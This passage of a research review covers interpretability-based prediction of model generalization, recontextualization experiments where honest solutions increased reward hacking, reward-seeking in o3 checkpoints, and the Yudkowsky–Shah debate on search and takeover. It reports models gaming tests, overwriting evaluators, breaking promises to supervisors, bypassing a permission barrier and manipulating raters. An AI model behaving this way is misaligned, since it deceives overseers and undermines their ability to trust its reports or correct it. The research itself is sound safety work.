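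A second experiment held the settings constant, using 79 models that turned English statements into questions and differed in little except their random seed. The training sentences fitted two rules, moving the main verb's auxiliary or moving the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary produces a question that starts with "Doesn't". Whether a model had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which rule it would follow, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

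### Predicting a rule without finding its cause

To test whether these heads carry out the rule they predict, Li and colleagues forced them to spread their attention evenly. In the English task, average accuracy on the unusual sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The models therefore didn't need the heads' attention patterns to follow the rule in that task.

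In the bracket models, some heads attended to the badly nested positions even on the unfamiliar strings. When the researchers evened out attention in models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule less. Other heads switched between the badly nested positions and the rest, depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more closely after the researchers evened out their attention, so an attention pattern that predicted rule-following in fact reduced it.

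This reversal depended on how the researchers classified heads. It appeared when they classified them by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which a forecaster would have to rely on, evening out attention tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. They describe the reversal as "a proof of existence".

A sign can still predict behaviour reliably without causing it. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change their response, but a doctor could still use hair colour to help predict it. The link may not hold in a new population, and it is hard to say when it will fail without knowing the cause.

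Causal tests on familiar inputs have a similar weakness. Evening out attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part of the network can seem unimportant on familiar inputs but matter a great deal on unusual ones, perhaps because other parts make up for its loss only in familiar cases. Counterfactual simulation also locates its variables on familiar questions, so it depends on those variables keeping the same role elsewhere, which they apparently did in most of the shifts that Huang and colleagues tried.

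### Explanations that generalize differently from the network

People can't follow the millions of numbers inside a network, so they usually study a simplified version. Friedman et al. (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such versions behave like the original. They trained small transformers on strings with several kinds of bracket, then simplified the transformers with standard tools, for example by keeping only the main directions of variation in their internal activity.

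The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar strings and less well on strings with new structures or deeper nesting. Some failed where the original succeeded, while others did the reverse. Friedman and colleagues found that a version that kept eight directions made roughly the same kinds of error as the original. It also failed on some unfamiliar strings that the original handled correctly, so a forecast based on it would have been too pessimistic about the original.

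Underspecification also affects explanations of a network, because many explanations can fit the same network on familiar data but differ on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation on unfamiliar inputs before they use it to predict behaviour on them.

### Choosing between models by their circuits

Several studies from 2026 had the less ambitious goal of ranking image classifiers by how well they would generalize. They relied on circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that account for a particular behaviour.

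Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract one circuit for each category in each kind of image, such as dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches. Their score is

average similarity of same-category circuits − average similarity of different-category circuits.

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and in sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.7, while the two comparisons between dogs and horses give 0.3 and 0.4. The score is the average similarity within categories minus the average between them, or 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. A low score means that the circuit for a category changes with the style of image, or that different categories have similar circuits.

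Researchers scored 48 classifiers on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, without using data from the style on which they were predicting accuracy. The ranking by score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by actual accuracy on unfamiliar styles. The best of three older measures, which compare activations and ignore the connections between neurons, reached 0.58.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the estimated ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled styles M grows. The chance of putting two models in the wrong order is at most

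σ² / (M m²),

where m is the true gap between their scores and σ measures how much that gap varies from one style to another. If σ equals m, three styles guarantee only that the chance is no more than one in three. The proof also needs an assumption to get from scores to accuracy, namely that the model that generalizes better always has the higher true score. They support this with experiments and don't derive it, so the correlation of 0.88 is stronger evidence than the theorem.

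*Inside-Out* (2026) proposes two circuit measures, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards. They correlated better with generalization than existing output-based measures, including accuracy on the line, by an average of 11.0% for the first and 45.3% for the second. According to the paper's supplement, the datasets for choosing a model include tissue images from different hospitals, a shift on which accuracy on the line has failed.

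Similar work on language models is at an earlier stage. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun measures whether a model uses the same circuit across inputs, and finds in three case studies that this predicts some aspects of generalization. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measure how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of its input changes. They prove that when this measure is near its maximum of 1, the network loses little accuracy on new combinations of familiar components.

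A circuit can also predict a model's errors well without adding any information beyond the model's outputs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that fewer connections carry a given behaviour, then uses the resulting circuit to predict the original model's errors. This circuit reaches a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit without the extra training. But the test defines errors by the original model's own scores for the possible answers, so those scores would have reached an AUC-ROC of 1.

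### Why did the model do that?

The researchers in these studies knew in advance which task they were studying and roughly what to look for, but someone investigating an odd chatbot response often knows neither. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help in that situation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused most of these errors, since the error appeared in only one of 30 responses when the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

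Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The researchers used these experiments to build a test in which a predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by 15 or less. Edits that had little effect are hard for the predictor to rule out, because the agent had thought them worth trying.

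Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. The first is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second is a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. The third is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features with short labels. The table gives the AUC-ROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

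| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and for a reasoning model. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found nothing that helped.

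The predictors did pay attention to the tools, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. When Gemma recommended a model that can't generate text as the basis for a chatbot, the written descriptions contained no sign that it represented this limitation. The predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that chatbots have to produce text would change nothing. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly decided that the default didn't matter, though it had been leaning towards the right answer before it read them.

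The tools usually described the edited feature and the behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. The predictor needed the connection between them, which the written descriptions stated for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Hints of that connection were common, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised the AUC-ROC by only 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether a model has better access to its own workings than an outsider does. They trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same amount of data for both. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The models apparently learned from the record of behaviour.

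### How far the negative result reaches

Activation-reading tools had done well at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases were easier than CHIVE's. A secret word, for example, may be active inside the model but appear nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. In CHIVE's cases, the causes were features of the prompt, which anyone could read.

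CHIVE describes its test as a proxy, because anyone with access to the model could run the edit and see what happens. Developers want these tools for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested and didn't mention it. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more elaborate behaviour, like deceiving a grader, may leave clearer traces. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score without running the edits.

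In a post on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the company's own safety reports. In one report, the company stated, based on such tools, that a model had regarded its way around a permission barrier as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it regarded the act as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims drawn from tool outputs "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". That seems right to me, since the tools failed to identify causes in cases where people could check the answer.

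### What could reconcile the results

Model size may partly explain why the results differ, because the bracket models had at most about 153,000 parameters and Gemma has 27 billion. But it can't be the only reason, because counterfactual simulation worked on Llama-3-8B, while the tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. Both of these models are small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues didn't try counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation. The positive results may therefore not extend to the largest models.

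A more likely explanation is that the successful methods were built for one task. Huang and colleagues had a specific variable in mind and used swaps to confirm that it affected the answer. CHIVE's tools describe whatever seems to be active on any subject and leave the predictor to work out what matters. The weak result on MMLU fits this explanation, because the researchers knew little about how the model answered those questions.

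The studies also tested different things. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the usual process is still running, which doesn't require identifying what disturbed it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) suggests that even a general tool can do this. It used sparse autoencoders on language models and found that typing errors and attempts to get around safety training activated more spurious concepts, enough to measure how unusual an input was. CHIVE required predictors to identify the cause of a behaviour and predict what would happen without it. They could read activations only from the original conversation, whereas counterfactual simulation reads them from the new input.

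Finally, the baselines differed. Counterfactual simulation had to beat a small model's confidence and some simple classifiers, while CHIVE's tools had to improve on what a leading language model could infer from the text. A leading model shown the price questions could check whether 7 lies between 5 and 9, and would find nearly all of Llama's mistakes without examining Llama's internals.

A fairer comparison would combine the two designs. For the random-number function, researchers could use functions that Gemma describes correctly to locate the activity that represents the largest possible result. They could then test whether swapping in the parameter names changes that activity, and use what they find to predict how Gemma will describe functions it hasn't seen. If these predictions were more accurate than those of a strong model that had read Gemma's earlier answers, looking inside Gemma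 would have provided useful information that the strong model didn't get from those answers. This approach would still work only for tasks whose method someone can write down. For the question of which treaty would better prevent a war, researchers would have to work out what a good answer depends on before they could look for it inside a model.

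## Whether models trained on correct answers take on the reasoning behind them

When researchers can't tell from a model's activations what method it uses, its training history may offer a clue. Developers often train models on sampled answers that passed a check, or reward such answers during reinforcement learning. The check often covers only the final answer, but the sampled text also includes the reasoning before it. If the new model picks up that reasoning, two developers could train on equally correct answers and get models that behave differently on new tasks.

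### Honest answers from a prompt that encourages cheating

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model only on honest solutions and found that it cheated more often afterwards. (TurnTrout is the AI researcher Alex Turner.) The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to write short programs. Each task came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case as an exception. The researchers counted a program that made such an exception as a hack.

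They first had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's request. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required exceptions, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time. To collect honest solutions, the researchers sampled ten per problem and used another language model to filter out hacks. They then searched by hand and removed two or three hacks that model had missed, which left 146 honest solutions. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these with the system prompt removed, as if it had written them in response to an ordinary request. They call this recontextualization.

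On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the model hacked less often than before. The honest answers alone therefore can't explain the increase.

The reasoning in the honest solutions suggests an explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one solution, GPT-4o-mini had to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model reasoned that it might have to return the first number to satisfy the test, then wrote a program that correctly returns the largest. But most solutions were less suspicious. The researchers picked ten at random and called two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

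The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The same training could have opposite effects. As an invented example, suppose training halves the chance that a model hacks, both when it has considered gaming the tests and when it hasn't. But the training solutions often discuss gaming the tests, so the model learns to consider it in 40% of its answers.

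| Model | Answers that consider gaming the tests | Hacks among those | Hacks among the rest | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers it, before training | 5% | 30% | 2% | 3.4% |
| Often considers it, before training | 60% | 30% | 2% | 18.8% |
| Either model, after training | 40% | 15% | 1% | 6.6% |

Training roughly doubles the rate of hacking in the first model and cuts it to about a third of its original rate in the second. On this account, what a model learns from honest answers depends on how its own reasoning compares with the reasoning in those answers.

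### How much the experiment can support

The researchers did not train a model on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would show whether the effect comes from the reasoning. It could instead come from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that doesn't seem to express them. Subliminal learning works best when both models started from the same network. Because the effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini, the researchers conclude that it isn't purely subliminal. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, and ariana_azarbal predicted that halving the number of solutions that mention tests would reduce the effect by only about 40% in that model, compared with 70% in the others.

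One of the comparisons also makes the effect look larger than it is. Recontextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on solutions that were all hacks. But the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so it may mainly have taught the model to hack when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt produced more hacking than any other setup.

The claim that the training and test problems came from the same distribution is also open to objection, because the researchers filtered hacks out of the training data but not at test time, which is itself a shift. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think recontextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

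Rewarding hacks causes much more hacking. *Steering RL Training* used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where a model could overwrite the function that evaluated its answer. Models trained with this loophole hacked about 79% of the time on new tasks, compared with about 0% for models trained without it. So ordinary training on correct answers need not lead to hacking, at least in a model that rarely hacks to begin with.

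The same experiment contains a better example of training that strengthens more than the correct answer. In another 14% of cases, the models trained with the loophole solved the problem correctly but also tried to overwrite the evaluation. In some runs, answers that relied only on the hack replaced some of these late in training. The models were becoming less likely to solve the problem, which the reward no longer required them to do.

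If removing a prompt can turn an instructed behaviour into a habit, adding one might keep a behaviour from becoming habitual. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model under a prompt that explicitly allows the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns it as a response to permission. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), this can partly prevent training on hacks from making a model misbehave more widely, though the model can still generalize in undesirable ways.

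### What a reward strengthens

Turner sees the recontextualization result as support for a view he has held since 2022. In his words, "What reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it." He contrasts this with the idea that training is a sieve that lets through only models that behave well. He thinks how a model generalizes depends on why it took the actions that earned the reward. He says this view led him to propose the experiment, although his prediction was less precise than the result.

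"Computations" could mean the written reasoning or the arithmetic inside the network, and the evidence for the two is very different. The claim about written reasoning follows almost directly from how training works. If x is the task, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r).

Training on a kept solution raises this sum, so it makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely. The reasoning is often much longer than the answer. One of the honest solutions had nearly 150 words of reasoning, including a plan for getting around wrong tests, before a two-line program.

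The claim about internal computation is less certain, because training can make a text more likely by strengthening a computation other than the one that produced it. Suppose a network that picks a number from a list has two internal signals, one for the largest number and one for the first. A number gets u points for being the largest and v points for being first, and the network is more likely to answer with a number that has more points. At the start, u = 2 and v = 0, so the network uses only the "largest" signal.

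Now the developer trains the network on its own correct answers to lists such as [9,2,7]. Raising u makes 9 more likely by the same amount as raising v, so gradient descent raises both equally, say to 3 and 1. The network has never used the "first" signal to get an answer, but training has strengthened it anyway. On [2,8], the network still scores 8 two points higher than 2. But if training also includes weight decay, that margin shrinks towards zero, because both rules fit these examples equally well.

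Turner's claim is partly right about this network, since reward doesn't strengthen a signal that is switched off. But reward can also strengthen computation that didn't lead to it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K arithmetic problems, with rewards only for correct answers. Researchers tracked 15 internal features at the model's twelfth layer. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active over 20 training steps, and those more active in wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving.

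The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, predicted these changes accurately. It says that

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Δs is how much the trait changes within the same answer. The first term is why a trait that does nothing useful can still spread if it tends to accompany correct answers.

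But this experiment can't show that training strengthened the internal computation. The researchers trained only the layers after the twelfth, so the measured features' activations on any given text couldn't change, and the second term was zero. The features became more active on average because the model wrote more of the texts that activate them. The result supports the claim about written text more than the claim about what happens inside the network.

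### Correct answers with mistakes in the steps

Recontextualization is unusual, but many developers train models on their own solutions that reach correct answers, and some of those solutions contain mistakes. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) studied the effects of repeating this training over several rounds. In each round, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems, and Zhang trained it on the ones that passed a check.

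One version of the check looked only at the final answer. A stricter version also recalculated the arithmetic, looked for unexplained changes in quantities, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. In Zhang's illustration, only the stricter version rejects a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45.

In the first round, 46,836 solutions had the correct final answer, and the stricter check rejected about 34% of them. Zhang reports that often 20–40% of correct solutions contain at least one arithmetic error or inconsistency. These flawed solutions resemble the lucky guesses that can pass a check when a model answers a question, but here they become training data.

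| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random, right or wrong | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the most common answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those that also passed the step checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

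Before training, the model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that Zhang did not train on. After one round, checking the steps made no clear difference, because scores can vary by one or two points between runs of the same test. After five rounds, the model trained with step checking was ahead by about five points on both sets.

With the answer-only check, the share of correct solutions whose steps also passed stayed flat or drifted down over the rounds. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct answers made a model's reasoning sounder on AIME problems. The results may differ because of how often flawed reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a and flawed reasoning with probability b, keeping only correct answers multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by a/b. With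 a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the share of sound solutions rises from 50% to 75% after one round of selection and to 90% after two. But if a slip such as 9 × 5 = 50 rarely affects the final answer, a/b is close to 1, and selection does almost nothing to remove it.

Zhang's result comes from a single small model and a rough check. The check accepts a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it can read are right, and it finds unexplained changes by matching words. It can therefore miss errors and raise false alarms, though a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions suggested that false alarms were rare. By the fifth round, the model trained with step checks also wrote more explicit calculations, 5.8 per solution compared with 4.4 under the answer-only check. Some of its advantage may therefore come from working in smaller steps rather than from avoiding flawed ones.

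### Aims that earn the same reward

Correct behaviour during training also does not always show which aim a model has learned. In the best-known early example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent on new inputs but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training.

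A language model could learn to pursue whatever is rewarded by its grader, the system or person that scores its outputs during training, rather than what its developer intends. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that follows its developer's intentions, because the two behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

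To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't.

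A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a model may not believe them or may recognize that it is being tested. In one trial that stated them in the prompt, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's, because in early experiments, where each model read about only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably agreed. The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained to please different parties: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time, but on three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

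Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply more influenced by whatever they had read.

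They also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
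| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents. Anyone who tested it only after it had come to believe that the grader rewards honesty would have found it fairly honest, but that result would have been a poor guide to its behaviour once the belief changed.

Training a model to hack had a similar effect. The nonprofit Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to edit the files containing their tests. After this training, the average grader gap on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than how to edit them.

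### Finding reward-seeking in other models

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that an unsuitable set-up could also cause a null result on a new model. They had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

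Reading the model's reasoning is easier but misses some cases. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. These results are better evidence for the internal version of Turner's claim than the feature measurements are, because they show that an internal computation helped to earn reward and became stronger during training. They still don't show that the reward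 strengthened this computation.

### Why more varied training might not help

The standard remedy for goal misgeneralization is to vary the training, such as by moving the coin around. An agent that always runs to the right then misses rewards, and training can correct it. But a reward-seeker earns rewards wherever the coin is, as long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

More varied training might even make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and others introduce a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They consider identifying these pressures crucial for designing interventions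 that address the root cause of misaligned traits.

A simple calculation shows how varied training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that earns a reward in that step by 1.01, and a trick specific to one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 1,000 steps in that environment, the trick still has 1,000 times the weight, because both have grown equally. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 steps evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's weight grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking works in all ten, so its weight grows about 21,000-fold and ends up nearly eight times that of any one trick.

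Doing what the developer intends also works in every environment, so varied training should favour that too. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it only where the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong behaviour in 2% of steps, and only reward-seeking earns a reward in those steps. In the same calculation, reward-seeking's weight relative to the intended strategy grows by a factor of about 1.2 after 1,000 steps and 7.3 after 10,000. With a perfect grader, the ratio would never change, so training wouldn't favour reward-seeking, but it also wouldn't remove it from a model that already had it.

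## Whether search outside the model is safer than search inside it

Training can favour reward-seeking when the grader makes mistakes, so a developer might prefer to leave a model's weights alone, sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest. Some AI safety researchers think this is safer because the search happens in ordinary software that people can read. Others think searching for high-scoring plans is dangerous whether it happens inside the model or outside it.

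### The case for searching outside

A developer who runs best-of-n can keep a log of every candidate, including those the scorer rejected. Suppose a model is fixing a bug and three of its 1,000 candidates delete the tests. A reviewer can find those three in the log even if the winning candidate is harmless. A network that compares options internally leaves no readable list of the options it rejected.

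The criterion is also explicit. Anyone can read a set of unit tests, and people can at least run a learned scorer on any answer. To find out what a trained model favours, researchers need much more elaborate tools, such as the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used to detect reward-seeking.

Best-of-n also keeps the result close to the original model, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. If the model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a billion tries, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a million, however bad the scorer is. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could make that answer the model's usual one.

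After reinforcement learning, a model may routinely write text that is 30 nats less likely under the original model. A difference of 30 nats is a factor of

e³⁰ ≈ 10¹³,

so text that the trained model writes nearly every time might turn up once in 10¹³ samples from the original. At 1,000 tokens per answer and a million tokens per second, drawing that many samples would take over 300 years. Best-of-1,000 moves the model by only about 6 nats.

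However, nats measure how far a model has moved, not how dangerous it has become. A harmless change of tone could make each token in a 1,000-token answer 3% more likely, which adds up to about 30 nats. But if the original model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly a third of the time, training it to give the wrong answer every time moves it by only 1.1 nats.

It is fairer to compare the harm each method does for the same gain in score. In the earlier example where quality and scoring error varied equally, about half of the winning score of 4.6 came from real quality. Training that taught the model only to exploit the scorer's errors could reach the same score with quality still at zero. Training might instead improve quality along with the score, and nobody knows in general which to expect. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model further than best-of-n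 for the same score.

### Searching for plans that score highly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that the search itself is dangerous. Discussing this with him in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that developers could build systems that understand the world better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He suggested that a system trained only to prove theorems might be one example, and that similar systems could then help make more powerful AI safe.

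Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have a common structure, in which a system looks for an input that leads to a high-scoring result, such as steps that end in a proof or actions that end in victory. He called this kind of search "the dangerous thing". He compared mathematical and strategic ability to driving red cars and driving blue cars, and said nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones.

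He allowed a partial exception for systems that keep the search separate. A program might prove a hard theorem by memorizing many shallow patterns and searching very deeply among them, without understanding mathematics as well as people do. He thought a theorem-prover with "search factored out" of a shallow network would probably become dangerous at a higher level of ability than other designs would. But he added that this was "not generally safe", and that he knew of no way to save the world with theorems alone.

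Raemon's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth that applies the argument to a system that only gives advice, such as one asked for a plan to cure cancer. If all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, many near the top would involve gaining money and power, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gaining power conflict with human values, which are complicated and hard to specify. A search that scores plans only on curing cancer will therefore tend to find harmful ones. People could read the plans before using them, but they would have to recognize the bad ones and might have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

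On this argument, it makes no difference whether the search runs inside a network or in a short script that calls one. However, a commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game instead of curing cancer, and chess programs search for winning moves without harming anyone. The argument doesn't show where the danger begins between chess and taking over the galaxy. Another commenter guessed that a safe system could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but has little to do with the physical world.

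Another reply was that chess programs are safe because their programmers can fully describe the moves the programs may consider. This suggests that distinguishing searches by what they can return is more useful than distinguishing them by whether they run inside or outside the model. A search through legal chess moves can't return a plan to bribe the opponent, wherever it runs, but a search through free text can, even if its log is complete and its criterion is public.

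### Shah's replies

In Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that plans with a very large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, and that such reasoning is a major source of danger. But he thought a system that only states its plans could stay safe for quite a while, and would cause a catastrophe only once its plans were too complicated for the people carrying them out to tell what they would lead to.

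Yudkowsky didn't think this helped much if the plans were powerful enough to matter. As Shah came to understand the point, a superintelligent system with the wrong aim would choose a plan that convinced its readers. The readers then act as the scorer in best-of-n, and a wide enough search will find plans that they overrate.

Shah also asked why the system would have the wrong aim to begin with, since many explanations seemed to assume it. Yudkowsky gave two reasons. One was goal misgeneralization, since he expected planning ability to carry over to new situations much further than the intended aim. The other was that the people who rate a system's behaviour make mistakes, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn that manipulating the raters earns higher ratings.

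Best-of-n selection doesn't give the model new aims, as training can, so it can't cause further goal misgeneralization. But if its scorer has learned from people's ratings, it can still favour answers that mislead the raters.

Shah has argued elsewhere that systems that don't search could be dangerous too. He thinks a large enough collection of reflex-like responses could do world-changing work or cause human extinction. By a reflex-like response he means one made without comparing options, as when a person reaches into a transparent pipe for a sandwich. If he is right, finding no search inside a network would not show that it was safe.

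Explicit search is also inefficient compared with heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work), and training strongly favours efficiency. Shah therefore doubts that people will find much explicit search inside trained networks. DeepMind's AlphaStar may be an example, since it reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, apparently without comparing many options before each action. But heuristics come from past experience, and it is hard to see how a network could design something unprecedented using them alone.

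Shah and Yudkowsky came close to identifying why they disagreed. Shah suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether arguments about a system's internal mechanisms are more trustworthy than arguments about what its training selects for. He granted that perfect knowledge of the mechanisms would be better, but nobody has that knowledge.

### How each side read reasoning models

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky contrasted GPT-3 with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People could make MuZero search more deeply, but GPT-3 had no such setting. He expected the AI that ends up killing everyone to become more dangerous "when you turn up a dial on it".

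Reasoning models can be adjusted in this way, because they can think for longer before answering. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, showed accuracy on AIME problems rising from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer. Some of Shah's critics thought this undermined his point about efficiency. Developers were willing to pay for wasteful search that tried many lines of thought and discarded most of them, because it worked.

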